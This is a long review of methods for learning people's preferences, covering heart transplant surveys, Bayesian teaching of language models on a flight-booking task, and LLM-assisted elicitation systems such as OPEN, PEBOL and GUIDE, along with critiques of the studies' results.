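Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. A question with two identical options has an information gain of 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A question that splits the possible users in half, and that each could answer with certainty, yields 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In studies with 15 people using simulations and 12 watching a real robot, participants found these questions easier than the volume-removal ones. In the simulations in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), robots using information gain also learned faster when people could answer "About Equal".

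The heart transplant algorithm avoids identical options by keeping the two profiles 0.3 apart where possible. But its cutting-plane questions get harder as its estimate of the person's weights improves, because the two options always have equal utility under that estimate. If the estimate is within 0.1 of the true weights, the options' true utilities differ by at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The prenatal program's early questions were much easier, since they were usually far from the woman's point of indifference. This is partly because the programs have different goals, and one that only has to choose a strategy can stop before it reaches such fine distinctions.

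### The study with real participants

Members of several academic communities took part, and 26 finished. More than half of those who finished had a doctorate, so they may have been more comfortable with tables of percentages than the general public. The algorithm asked each of them between 17 and 74 questions, 39.8 on average, before it reached its target accuracy of 0.05. They then answered ten more random questions to test the result.

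Another 22 people quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the study discarded their answers. Almost half of those who started therefore had no influence on the final policy. If impatient people have different values from those who finished, the average weights will be biased. The dropouts also show a practical disadvantage of trying to learn the whole function. With stored answers, the prenatal program, by contrast, needed fewer than ten questions on average to recommend a strategy.

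The table shows how often the learned utility functions agreed with the participants' answers to the test questions. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, an answer counts as agreeing if the chosen option's estimated utility was no more than 0.05 below the other's.

| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
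| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

Zilberstein and colleagues are too generous in reading the last row as near-perfect agreement, because a tolerance of 0.1 automatically accepts any choice between options whose estimated utilities are that close. In 6.4% of their clear choices, participants still picked an option whose estimated utility was more than 0.1 below the alternative's. If everyone had linear preferences and had answered without error, the algorithm's accuracy guarantee would limit this gap to about 0.07. Larger gaps must come from mistakes, changing preferences or a utility function that isn't linear.

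An exact accuracy of 80% is still respectable, because people don't always give the same answer when a question is repeated, as the kidney study showed. But the heart transplant study doesn't report how well one set of average weights would have predicted everyone's choices, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy came from learning each person's own weights.

### Language models as a test of linearity

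Participants could also explain their choices in writing, and 13 of them did so at least once. Zilberstein and colleagues gave the participants' answers and explanations to three language models, which predicted the answers to the test questions. A language model could in principle learn a threshold or an exception that a weighted sum can't represent.

| Prediction method | Accuracy across the three models |
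|---|---|
| Linear utility function alone | 82.3% |
| Language model with answers and explanations | 64.6–73.1% |
| Language model that also received the linear weights and prediction | 72.3–79.2% |
| Linear prediction for gaps above 0.1, language model otherwise | 74.6–77.7% |

None of the language models improved on the linear function. The method in the last row did worse than the linear function alone, so the language models must have been less accurate than the linear function on the close comparisons, where there was the most room for improvement.

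This is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear. The 13 participants answered ten questions each, so the difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130. Two of the three models, GPT-5.4 mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, were small. The previous answers may also have favoured the linear function, because the algorithm chose questions to distinguish between sets of linear weights. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research showing that data collected this way can be less useful for other kinds of model.

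### From individual weights to a policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility function. In simulations with records from April to December 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility of the best allocation possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the existing US rules. Averaging the weights is equivalent to maximising the participants' average utility only if their utilities are on a common scale, and the choice of scale is a convention. The average also hides disagreement between participants. The weight for biologically hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some participants must have given these patients far more weight than the policy uses.

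The two ratios also depend on where the utility scale starts, which is another convention. The policy's success doesn't show that the weights needed to be so precise. Life years had the highest average weight, at 0.37, and a simple policy of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years already achieved 0.92. Survival on the waiting list came next, at 0.28, but differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the best and worst policies in the simulation. Many of the questions therefore refined a tradeoff that hardly affected this decision. Those questions could still be useful if future policies differ more on survival.

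### Are moral preferences suitable for this method?

Choosing each question in light of earlier answers is a form of active learning. Keswani and colleagues argue that using it to learn moral preferences assumes that the preferences are stable, the model can represent them, and the answers aren't too noisy. They tested what happens when each assumption fails by simulating people who weighed 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. They compared random questions with two active methods. One picks a pair close to a tie under the current estimate, much like the heart study's cutting-plane phase, and the other picks the pair with the highest information gain.

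To test stability, they had the simulated people change their weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. With five features, the information-gain method usually recovered and overtook random questioning. With ten features and a late change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on outdated answers. The heart study has six outcomes, so its risk probably lies between these cases. Its participants were also weighing unfamiliar outcomes, and people are most likely to form preferences as they go when the outcomes are unfamiliar. The algorithm's cuts are permanent, so if a participant changed their mind halfway through, their first few answers could already have ruled out their new weights. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight, though this would make the interview longer. Many people's weights in the kidney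 study did not hold the next day, and the heart study can't show whether its participants' weights would, because the ten test questions came straight after the others.

Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the simulated people used a very different kind of model, such as a decision tree, or considered many features that the system didn't know about. A similar mismatch could easily occur with heart transplant policies. A participant might care about the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients only when it falls below the rate for everyone else, which no fixed weight can express. The comparison with language models would have revealed such a pattern only if it was common and the models were able to detect it.

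The effect of noise depended on the source of the errors. If people had fixed weights but made mistakes on close comparisons, the information-gain method beat random questions even with a lot of noise, while the method that asks about near-ties lost its advantage as the noise increased. If the weights varied from one question to the next, neither method helped much unless the variation was small. The heart transplant participants' answers fit both explanations, since varying weights also change the answers to close comparisons first.

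Zilberstein and colleagues compared active and random questions only in simulations where every simulated person had fixed, linear preferences. To find out whether their method saves real people any questions, they would have to ask some participants random questions and others active ones, then compare how well the resulting weights predict later choices.

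## Flight booking: learning from the choices a user makes

Almost half of the people who started the heart transplant questionnaire did not finish it. A flight-booking assistant may not need a questionnaire, because its user has to choose flights anyway and each choice is evidence of how they weigh price, time and convenience. *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001), an early statement of this idea, treats a person's past decisions as constraints on their utility function, much as other methods treat answers to questions.

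Suppose a user with weights w sees flights x, y and z and books x. If x really is the best of the three for them, then

w·(x − y) ≥ 0 and w·(x − z) ≥ 0.

One booking therefore gives two preference constraints, though it doesn't show whether the user prefers y or z. Unlike the heart transplant algorithm, the assistant can't design the questions, because airlines decide which flights exist. A choice that almost anyone would make removes very little of the feasible set.

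### A booking game with 624 users

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn from choices in this way. It used a simplified version of a booking game from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1. A simulated user has a linear utility with one weight per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means the user strongly prefers cheap flights. Five possible weights for each of four features give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the one where every weight is 0.

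Each conversation has five rounds. In each round, the assistant recommends one of three random flights, and the user then says which one they prefer. After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

As a benchmark, they wrote a program that does the Bayesian calculation exactly. It starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users, eliminates every user who would have chosen differently, and rescales the rest. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight with the highest utility under that average. As in the prenatal program, this maximises expected utility because utility is linear in the unknown numbers.

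An invented example with three possible users shows one update. The flights differ only in duration and price. Flight 1 scores 0.2 on duration and 0.6 on price, flight 2 scores 0.9 and 0.1, and flight 3 scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Possible user | Weights (duration, price) | Utility of flight 1 | Utility of flight 2 | Utility of flight 3 | Probability before | Probability after user books flight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
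| Cares only about time | −1, 0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Cares about both | −1, −1 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Cares only about money | 0, −1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |

The average weights are now −1 for duration and −0.5 for price. Suppose the next choice is between flight 4 (0.1 on duration, 0.9 on price), flight 5 (0.3 on both) and flight 6 (0.8 on duration, 0.1 on price). Their expected utilities are −0.55, −0.45 and −0.85, so the assistant recommends flight 5. This is the best flight if the user cares about both duration and price, but a user who cares only about duration would prefer flight 4. The assistant will learn which weights are the user's when they pick one of these two flights.

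Five choices are not enough to identify each of the 624 users with certainty. Each choice is among three flights, so given the flights on offer, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of choices. Doubling all of a user's weights changes none of their choices, so 80 of the users duplicate others, which leaves 544 to tell apart.

### Language models before any extra training

The exact assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, stayed at 37%. Most of the other language models improved little. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. Human volunteers who played the assistant for a subset of 48 simulated users went from 39% to 47%.

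The exact assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected utility, which is not always the one the user is most likely to choose. Its accuracy is therefore not quite the upper limit that Qiu and colleagues say it is. Suppose three kinds of user are equally likely, and two slightly prefer one flight while the third strongly prefers another. The assistant may recommend the second flight and be wrong two times out of three. A near miss and a terrible recommendation also lower accuracy equally, so accuracy is only a rough guide to the user's loss.

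Gemma did no better when asked to reason step by step, when given 30 rounds instead of five, or when shown plain numbers instead of times and prices. It was bad both at choosing a flight from known preferences and at working out those preferences. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma the exact assistant's conclusions about the user, it still picked the right flight only 38% of the time. When they instead asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and had an ordinary program choose the flight from those ratings, accuracy rose to 48%, still far below 81%.

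### Teaching with educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on 6,240 sample conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant in the samples always recommends the flight the user wants. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it recommends whatever the exact assistant would, including its mistakes. The models learn to predict the recommendations, and the samples don't include the probabilities behind them.

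The table shows each model's accuracy on flights after the first and fifth rounds, and its accuracy after the fifth round on two tasks that were not part of the training.

| Model | Extra training | Flights, first round | Flights, fifth round | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
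| Llama 3 8B | None | 36% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct answers | 48% | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 57% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 43% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 55% | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The example with three users suggests why a teacher that is often wrong works better than one that is always right. After the user books flight 1, the correct next recommendation is flight 4 for one possible user and flight 5 for the other, and nothing in the conversation so far distinguishes them. A model trained on correct answers is therefore trained on the same history followed by different recommendations, and it can't learn a rule that predicts which will come next. The Bayesian teacher recommends flight 5 both times because its recommendation depends only on what the assistant has seen, so the model can learn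 to predict it.

In principle, a model trained on enough correct answers could average over the users and learn much the same rule. But Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement from training on more examples, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

They did rule out two other explanations. The first was that wrong answers help simply by preventing the model from memorising its training data. When they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, roughly the Bayesian teacher's error rate, Gemma reached only 45%. The second was that the Bayesian teacher had an unfair advantage because its prior matched the simulated users exactly. Training with a teacher whose prior was deliberately wrong and also contradicted Gemma's own assumptions still brought Gemma to 66%, above the 61% from correct answers.

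### Hotels, shirts and real people

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance, price, rating and amenities as the features, so success there shows only modest generalisation. Web shopping is a harder test, with descriptions of real products and simulated users who want things like a machine-washable shirt or a bed with drawers. All the possible preferences are hard to list, so there is no exact assistant for a model to imitate. Bayesian teaching on flights still helped, though for Qwen it was not significantly better than teaching with correct answers. Models trained directly on shopping conversations did better still, scoring 81% to 84%.

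Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. Each person rated how much they cared about the four features and then chose from five sets of flights. All the assistants, including the exact one, were much less accurate with these people than with simulated users. The models with Bayesian teaching improved from round to round. The models without extra training did well from the start, mainly because many people want similar things, but they learned nothing. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that such models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. These rules stop working when a user has unusual preferences.

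People's choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency, but the linear model may be part of the cause. Four ratings on a five-point scale can't represent a rule such as "never before 7 a.m.", or a willingness to pay more for a direct flight only when the trip is long. Someone with such preferences would seem inconsistent even if they always chose the flight they wanted.

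With these users, the models trained with Bayesian teaching outperformed the exact assistant they had learned from. Gemma also outperformed it with simulated users who chose wrongly 10% to 60% of the time. Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust to noise than explicit calculations. But their exact assistant is a weak baseline here because it treats every choice as a hard constraint. An explicit calculation with a logistic model of response noise would be a fairer comparison.

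### What the trained models represent

A model could imitate the exact assistant's recommendations without keeping track of the user's preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma, to find out whether they track those preferences. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma made the same recommendation as the exact assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% after training on correct answers. Its uncertainty was also more closely correlated with the exact assistant's (0.61, against 0.30).

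Tsvilodub and colleagues first used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to look for the exact assistant's beliefs, meaning its probabilities for each of the user's weights. In both trained versions, the probes began to recover these beliefs around layers 15 to 25 of the network's 42, but they recovered almost nothing from the original model. After four rounds, the recovered beliefs were closer to the exact assistant's in the version trained with Bayesian teaching, with a divergence of 0.25, than in the version trained on correct answers, with 0.40. A divergence of 0 would be a perfect match.

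A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, the researchers averaged Gemma's activity over 500 conversations in which the user clearly had a particular preference, such as for cheap flights. They blended that average into the network's activity during other conversations and checked whether Gemma's recommendations changed when, and only when, the exact assistant's would have. The version with Bayesian teaching scored 0.77, while the other scored 0.52, about what it would score if the edit had no effect.

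They then swapped these patterns between the two versions:

| Version of Gemma that makes the recommendation | With its own belief pattern | With the other version's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Better beliefs explain part of the advantage, since they improved the version trained on correct answers. That version still fell well short of 0.77, so it also seems to use its beliefs less well. Some of the shortfall could be an artefact, because a pattern from one network may not fit another perfectly, even when both began as the same model.

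In another test, which avoids that problem, Tsvilodub and colleagues had an ordinary program calculate the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had recovered. Agreement with the exact assistant rose only from 84% to 86% for the version trained with Bayesian teaching, but from 69% to 78% for the version trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers had therefore taught Gemma more about the user than its recommendations showed.

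Even the better version doesn't seem to update its probabilities after every round, as the exact assistant does. When the researchers restricted the flow of information so that Gemma had to update step by step, agreement fell to 56%, but it fell only to 68% when Gemma could gather all the earlier choices at once.

### Newer models

The language models that Qiu and colleagues tested without extra training all date from 2025 or earlier, and the October 2026 follow-up used the same small ones. Gemma's 37% therefore doesn't show what an assistant can do in late 2026. A current model that can write and run code could carry out the exact calculation for 624 users. Bayesian teaching may be more useful for tasks like web shopping, where the possible preferences are too varied to list.

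Evidence on current models comes from a different task. In *JARVIS-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected four to six weeks of daily logs from 42 people, on things like food, work, exercise and shopping, and added about as many synthetic events. They asked 54 models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The best model was right 55.0% of the time with the full log. The best score was 73.2% when models also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers. Inferring preferences from behaviour is clearly still difficult, but there is no exact assistant for daily life to compare the models with, and some of the missing answers may not be in the logs.

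*Agentic-Priors* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using seven datasets of people's choices. On four of them, a language model that read a user's earlier choices fell further behind a Bayesian learner as the choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points. On the other three, it improved about as fast as the Bayesian learner but started from a lower point. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones accumulated evidence better, and that their updates occasionally matched the correct posterior.

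### What choices leave out

Better reasoning can't extract information that the choices don't contain. If every flight a user sees has one stop, the number of stops cancels out of x − y, so the user's choices don't reveal their weight on stops. The assistant may book well for months and still not know how much the user values a direct flight. When Qiu and colleagues selected sets of flights that were especially informative about each simulated user, the exact assistant was almost perfect after five sets. A real assistant couldn't select sets this well, because the selection depended on the user's true weights.

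A user's choice also shows only how the options on offer compare. The simulated users had to pick one of three flights, so someone who found all three acceptable and someone who would rather have taken the train could make the same choices. An assistant that learns only from such choices can rank flights but can't tell when it should suggest not flying.

Some choices don't reflect preferences. An employee may always book the cheapest fare because company policy requires it, and an assistant that learned from those trips would choose the wrong flights for the employee's holiday. Other people take whatever is at the top of the list. This is a particular problem when the assistant makes recommendations, because a user who accepts one out of convenience appears to confirm its guess about their preferences. This couldn't happen with Qiu and colleagues' simulated users, who always chose according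 to their weights, regardless of what the assistant recommended.

Old choices can also mislead the exact assistant if the user's preferences have since changed, because it gives the first round as much weight as the last. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 language models on preferences that had changed during a long history and on others that had stayed the same. Every model did worse on the changed preferences, though the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points and accuracy was low on both.

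Finally, attributes often vary together. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who picks an expensive JetBlue flight. The booking alone doesn't show whether they like JetBlue enough to pay more for it or like expensive flights. If the user asks for "the JetBlue flight", the wording suggests that they chose it for the airline. In the original version of the game, users described the flight they wanted in their own words. A model that treated the wording as evidence of the user's preferences was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used it only to work out which flight the user meant.

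## News and investment advice: language models that put the questions

In the heart transplant survey, researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, and every flight in the booking game had the same four features. An assistant that recommends news articles has no such list. Readers care about topic, tone, length and much else, and someone has to decide which attributes to include before a program can learn how much each one matters. A language model can suggest plausible attributes for almost any subject, and it can turn a comparison between two lists of numbers into a question that people understand. But the small models in the flight experiments were bad at updating their estimates of a user's preferences from one choice to the next. Several systems therefore use a language model to find the attributes and word the questions, and a separate Bayesian program to update the estimates after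 each answer and choose the next question.

### GATE: one language model does everything

The idea grew out of an experiment with no such division. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to question people for up to five minutes, then use the transcript to predict their answers to a set of test questions. They called this method GATE, for generative active task elicitation. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

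GPT-4 made better predictions in all three subjects when it asked people yes-or-no questions than when they wrote a paragraph about their preferences, though the groups were too small to establish this for the moral questions. People who wrote a paragraph also overestimated how much it covered. For articles, their average rating of its coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale after they saw the test articles.

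GPT-4 chose these questions without calculating how informative each would be. Participants in a later study of the same approach complained that it repeated questions, and one wrote that it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'".

### OPEN: a Bayesian program chooses the comparison

That later study was Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, whose team included all four of the researchers behind GATE. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

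1. GPT-4 lists ten attributes for the subject, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The Bayesian program draws a sample of possible users, each with a weight for every attribute. The weights average zero and vary most for the attributes that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. The program considers pairs of imaginary articles that each have exactly two of the ten attributes. There are 45 such articles and 990 pairs, and it picks the pair with the highest information gain.
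4. GPT-4 turns this pair into a question and writes an example article for each side.
5. The program updates its sample with the user's answer and returns to step 3.

The sample replaces an exact posterior, which would be too hard to compute. This is called a particle filter, and each possible user is a particle. Suppose one particle has a weight of 1 on science and −1 on celebrities, and another has the opposite weights. The program offers an article about science and travel or one about celebrities and travel. Both articles are about travel, so only the other topics affect the choice. Under OPEN's logistic model, a user with the first particle's weights would choose science 88% of the time, and a user with the second's would choose it 12% of the time. If the real user chooses science, the first particle therefore counts about seven times as much as the second. The program then fits a bell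 curve to the reweighted sample and draws new particles from it.

The posterior covers only uncertainty about the ten weights. GPT-4 also labels each real article with whichever of the ten attributes it has, and the program treats those labels as correct. If GPT-4 mislabels an article or leaves out an attribute that matters to the reader, OPEN can become confident in the wrong recommendation.

### What about 40 readers per condition showed

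Handa and colleagues tested OPEN and several variants with 39 to 48 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two New York Times articles 15 times. The researchers scored each system by how much its accuracy had improved from its level before the first answer, added up over time, so early improvements counted more.

OPEN did better than a version in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons. Its Bayesian program also predicted the readers' choices better than GPT-4 did from the same sequence of questions. People were much worse at expressing their preferences when they saw only the two options' attributes as numbers, without GPT-4's wording, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

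GPT-4 made far better predictions from answers to open-ended questions than from comparisons, whether GPT-4 or the Bayesian program had chosen the comparisons. A reader who writes three sentences about their interests gives more information than one who picks option A. OPEN still scored higher overall, because its Bayesian predictions more than made up for its less informative questions. But the Bayesian program could process only choices between two options, so the study couldn't combine open-ended questions with Bayesian prediction.

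The scoring probably exaggerates the advantage of Bayesian prediction. OPEN's weights start with an average of zero, so its first predictions are no better than chance. GPT-4 may already be able to predict which articles most people like, which would leave it less room to improve. The comparison between OPEN's questions and GPT-4's doesn't have this problem, because the Bayesian program made the predictions in both cases.

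Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten attributes by importance. These rankings predicted people's choices less well than the weights OPEN learned. One reason is that many choices can't be predicted from a ranking alone, such as the choice between an article with the first and tenth attributes and one with the second and third.

### PEBOL: beliefs about items instead of attributes

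*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) presents PEBOL, a system that keeps a separate probability distribution for how much the user would like each item, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of using attribute weights. PEBOL draws a random value from each distribution and selects the item with the highest draw, which favours items that are either promising or still uncertain. GPT-3.5 then picks an aspect of that item's description and asks whether the user likes it.

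A smaller language model estimates how strongly each item's description implies the preference the user just stated. Suppose the user wants a children's film, and the model gives *The Lion King* 0.9 and *Titanic* 0.05. Both films started with an expected utility of 0.5. *The Lion King* rises to (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63, and *Titanic* falls to (1 + 0.05)/3 = 0.35.

This update can penalise an item unfairly, since someone who enjoys children's films may also love *Titanic*. This weakness could not have shown up in the published test, because each of the 100 simulated users liked exactly one of 100 items. PEBOL's score for each user was 1 divided by the rank of the favourite item, or zero if the item was outside the top ten, and these scores were averaged. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the better of two language models working alone. Its lead over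 that model was smaller for films (0.18 to 0.15) and recipes (0.17 to 0.16).

### An informative question can be worth nothing

OPEN picks the question with the highest information gain. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), one of the first attempts to add such a calculation to a language model, did the same. The prenatal program instead picked the question with the highest value of information. The hotel example shows how much these two measures can differ.

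After the user has said "A" rather than "C", the weight on quiet, w, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.467 and 1. The assistant could now ask whether w is above 0.8. For example, it could ask the user to choose between a hotel that scores 0.1 higher on quiet and one that scores 0.4 higher on closeness. The probability that w is above 0.8 is 0.375, so if the user makes no mistakes, the information gain is

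−0.375 log₂ 0.375 − 0.625 log₂ 0.625 ≈ 0.95 bits.

If w is above 0.8, hotel A is clearly best. If it isn't, w averages 0.633, and A's expected utility is 0.643, still above B's 0.60. The assistant will book A whatever the user says, so asking the question can't improve its choice.

| Question | Information gain about w | Best hotel after each answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is w above 0.733? | 1 bit | A or A | 0 |
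| Is w above 0.8? | 0.95 bits | A or A | 0 |
| "A or B?" | 0.71 bits | A or B | 0.007 |

The most informative yes-or-no question, which splits the remaining range in half at 0.733, also has no value because its answer can't change the booking. Only "A or B?" can change it, yet a system that ranks the three questions by information gain puts that one last.

Information gain is still a reasonable choice when the assistant doesn't know which options it will face. To calculate the value of information, a system needs a list of options and an estimate of how good each one is for every possible user. For example, the user may visit another city next month, where the best hotel depends on whether w is 0.7 or 0.9. OPEN is in a similar position, because readers judge articles that its program has never processed.

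But for a single decision among known options, information gain can waste the user's time. It also gives no natural stopping point, because it is measured in bits, which can't be compared directly with the effort of answering. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant that used the value of information completed tasks more successfully and asked fewer questions than one that used information gain.

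### GUIDE: new attributes and several kinds of evidence

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of OPEN's limitations, its fixed list of attributes and its reliance on pairwise comparisons. The system recommends investment portfolios. It keeps 200 particles, each with a set of weights on attributes such as risk, fees and income, and uses Claude Opus 4.7 for the parts that involve language.

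GUIDE can add attributes during the conversation. If an investor mentions sustainability, the language model can propose it as a new attribute and define it as a weighted average of features in the catalogue. For example, the "risk tolerance" attribute gives risk level a weight of −1, volatility −0.9, the share of equities −0.6, fixed income 0.6 and liquidity 0.3. Despite the name, more weight on this attribute leads to safer portfolios. The program accepts a proposal only if it refers to real features, adds something that the existing attributes don't cover, and doesn't combine conflicting features. This goes further than OPEN, but GUIDE still can't model a preference for something the catalogue doesn't record.

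GUIDE updates the same particles using answers to several types of question. An investor may choose between two portfolios, say which of two attributes matters more, confirm a rule, or describe in writing what they want. For each type, GUIDE has a formula for how well an answer fits a given set of weights, and it multiplies each particle's probability by the result.

Free text is the hardest kind of input to handle. The language model scores how strongly a statement such as "I love volatility" supports or opposes each attribute, and the program converts these scores into a limited shift in the particles' probabilities. Bayes' rule requires the probability that an investor with given weights would write that sentence. The language model doesn't estimate this, so Tiwari and colleagues call the result a "quasi-likelihood". They therefore had to decide for themselves how much a sentence should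 count relative to a choice between two portfolios.

Rules cover preferences that weights can't express, like the traveller's refusal to fly before 7 a.m. An investor might want "nothing above 40% risk", or accept high fees only for higher returns. A hard rule removes every portfolio that breaks it. A soft rule multiplies the probability of a particle that violates it by e^(−2cv), where c is the confidence in the rule and v is the size of the violation. With a confidence of 0.8 and a violation of 0.5, the particle keeps 45% of its probability. GUIDE can ask whether a rule is absolute, and it relaxes a hard rule if the investor's choices keep breaking it, so one careless statement needn't permanently exclude the best portfolio.

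GUIDE takes its prior from a US survey of investors, the National Financial Capability Study. A program searches the survey for groups that differ from the average by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale. For example, if investors aged 55 or older score 12 points below average on time horizon, and 80% of them are below average, the program turns this into a rule with a confidence of 0.8. A developer can edit or reject the rule. GUIDE applies the survey rules only after its first search for attributes, so that the rules don't bias that search towards the typical investor.

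GUIDE chooses a question by estimating how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. In the hotel example, this works much better than ordinary information gain. After the answer "A", only two rankings are possible: A, B, C and B, A, C. Asking whether w is above 0.8 gives 0.15 bits about the ranking, while asking "A or B?" gives 0.71 bits, so GUIDE's measure would favor "A or B?"

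This advantage probably shrinks with a catalogue of 75 portfolios. A tiny change in the weights can swap the 40th and 41st portfolios, so almost every particle may produce a different order. Uncertainty about the order is then nearly the same as uncertainty about the weights, and GUIDE again counts answers as useful even when they can't change its recommendation.

### The test with 75 portfolios

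Tiwari and colleagues invented five investors, including an aggressive young one, a conservative retiree and one who cares about sustainability. Each had a hidden linear utility function. Claude Sonnet 5 played the investors, describing their preferences in ordinary language without revealing the function's weights. Every system ran 50 times with each investor. Each run lasted 15 turns, and after each turn the system recommended one of the same 75 portfolios. Tiwari and colleagues also tested simpler versions of GUIDE that asked only for pairwise comparisons. The table shows the average loss.

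| System | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.541 | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.499 | 0.461 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE: comparisons only | 0.442 | 0.269 | 0.233 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE: comparisons and survey prior | 0.444 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.126 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| GUIDE: comparisons, survey prior and new attributes | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
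| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

By turn 5, the full version of GUIDE had a loss more than 90% lower than that of OPEN or PEBOL. Tiwari and colleagues credit both the survey prior and the search for new attributes, but their results support only the search. Adding the survey prior to the simplest version didn't improve it at any turn in the table, while then adding new attributes cut the loss at turn 5 from 0.237 to 0.042. The prior may help when combined with new attributes, but they didn't test new attributes without it.

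The comparison with OPEN is not entirely fair. OPEN and PEBOL used GPT-5.4 mini for their language tasks, while GUIDE used the larger Claude Opus 4.7. OPEN also had to describe every portfolio with ten yes-or-no attributes, so two portfolios with different levels of risk could get the same description. GUIDE could use the numerical features from which the hidden utility functions were built. OPEN's high loss after 15 turns may therefore come mostly from its coarse descriptions rather than its choice of questions.

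GUIDE's lead over ordinary language models was also less clear. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 question the investors and recommend portfolios without any Bayesian program. For the young investor and the retiree, GUIDE reached its lowest loss sooner, but for the other three investors it was only competitive with the language models.

Full GUIDE's loss rose from 0.038 at turn 5 to 0.081 at turn 15, while the loss of the version with new attributes but only pairwise comparisons fell to 0.027. Tiwari and colleagues think that late in the conversation, a type of question GUIDE hasn't used recently can look informative, and that asking it can then make accurate weights less accurate. If GUIDE's formulas described the investors' answers well, more answers should generally have helped. The rise in loss therefore suggests that at least one of the formulas for rules, free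 text or attribute comparisons treats answers as stronger or weaker evidence than they are.

Tiwari and colleagues recommend the full system for short conversations and a simpler set of questions for long ones. They expect GUIDE's stopping rule to end most conversations before the rebound, but it was switched off in the test so that every system had 15 turns. The rule ends a conversation once uncertainty about the order of the portfolios is low and stable, which can happen even when the recommendation is bad.

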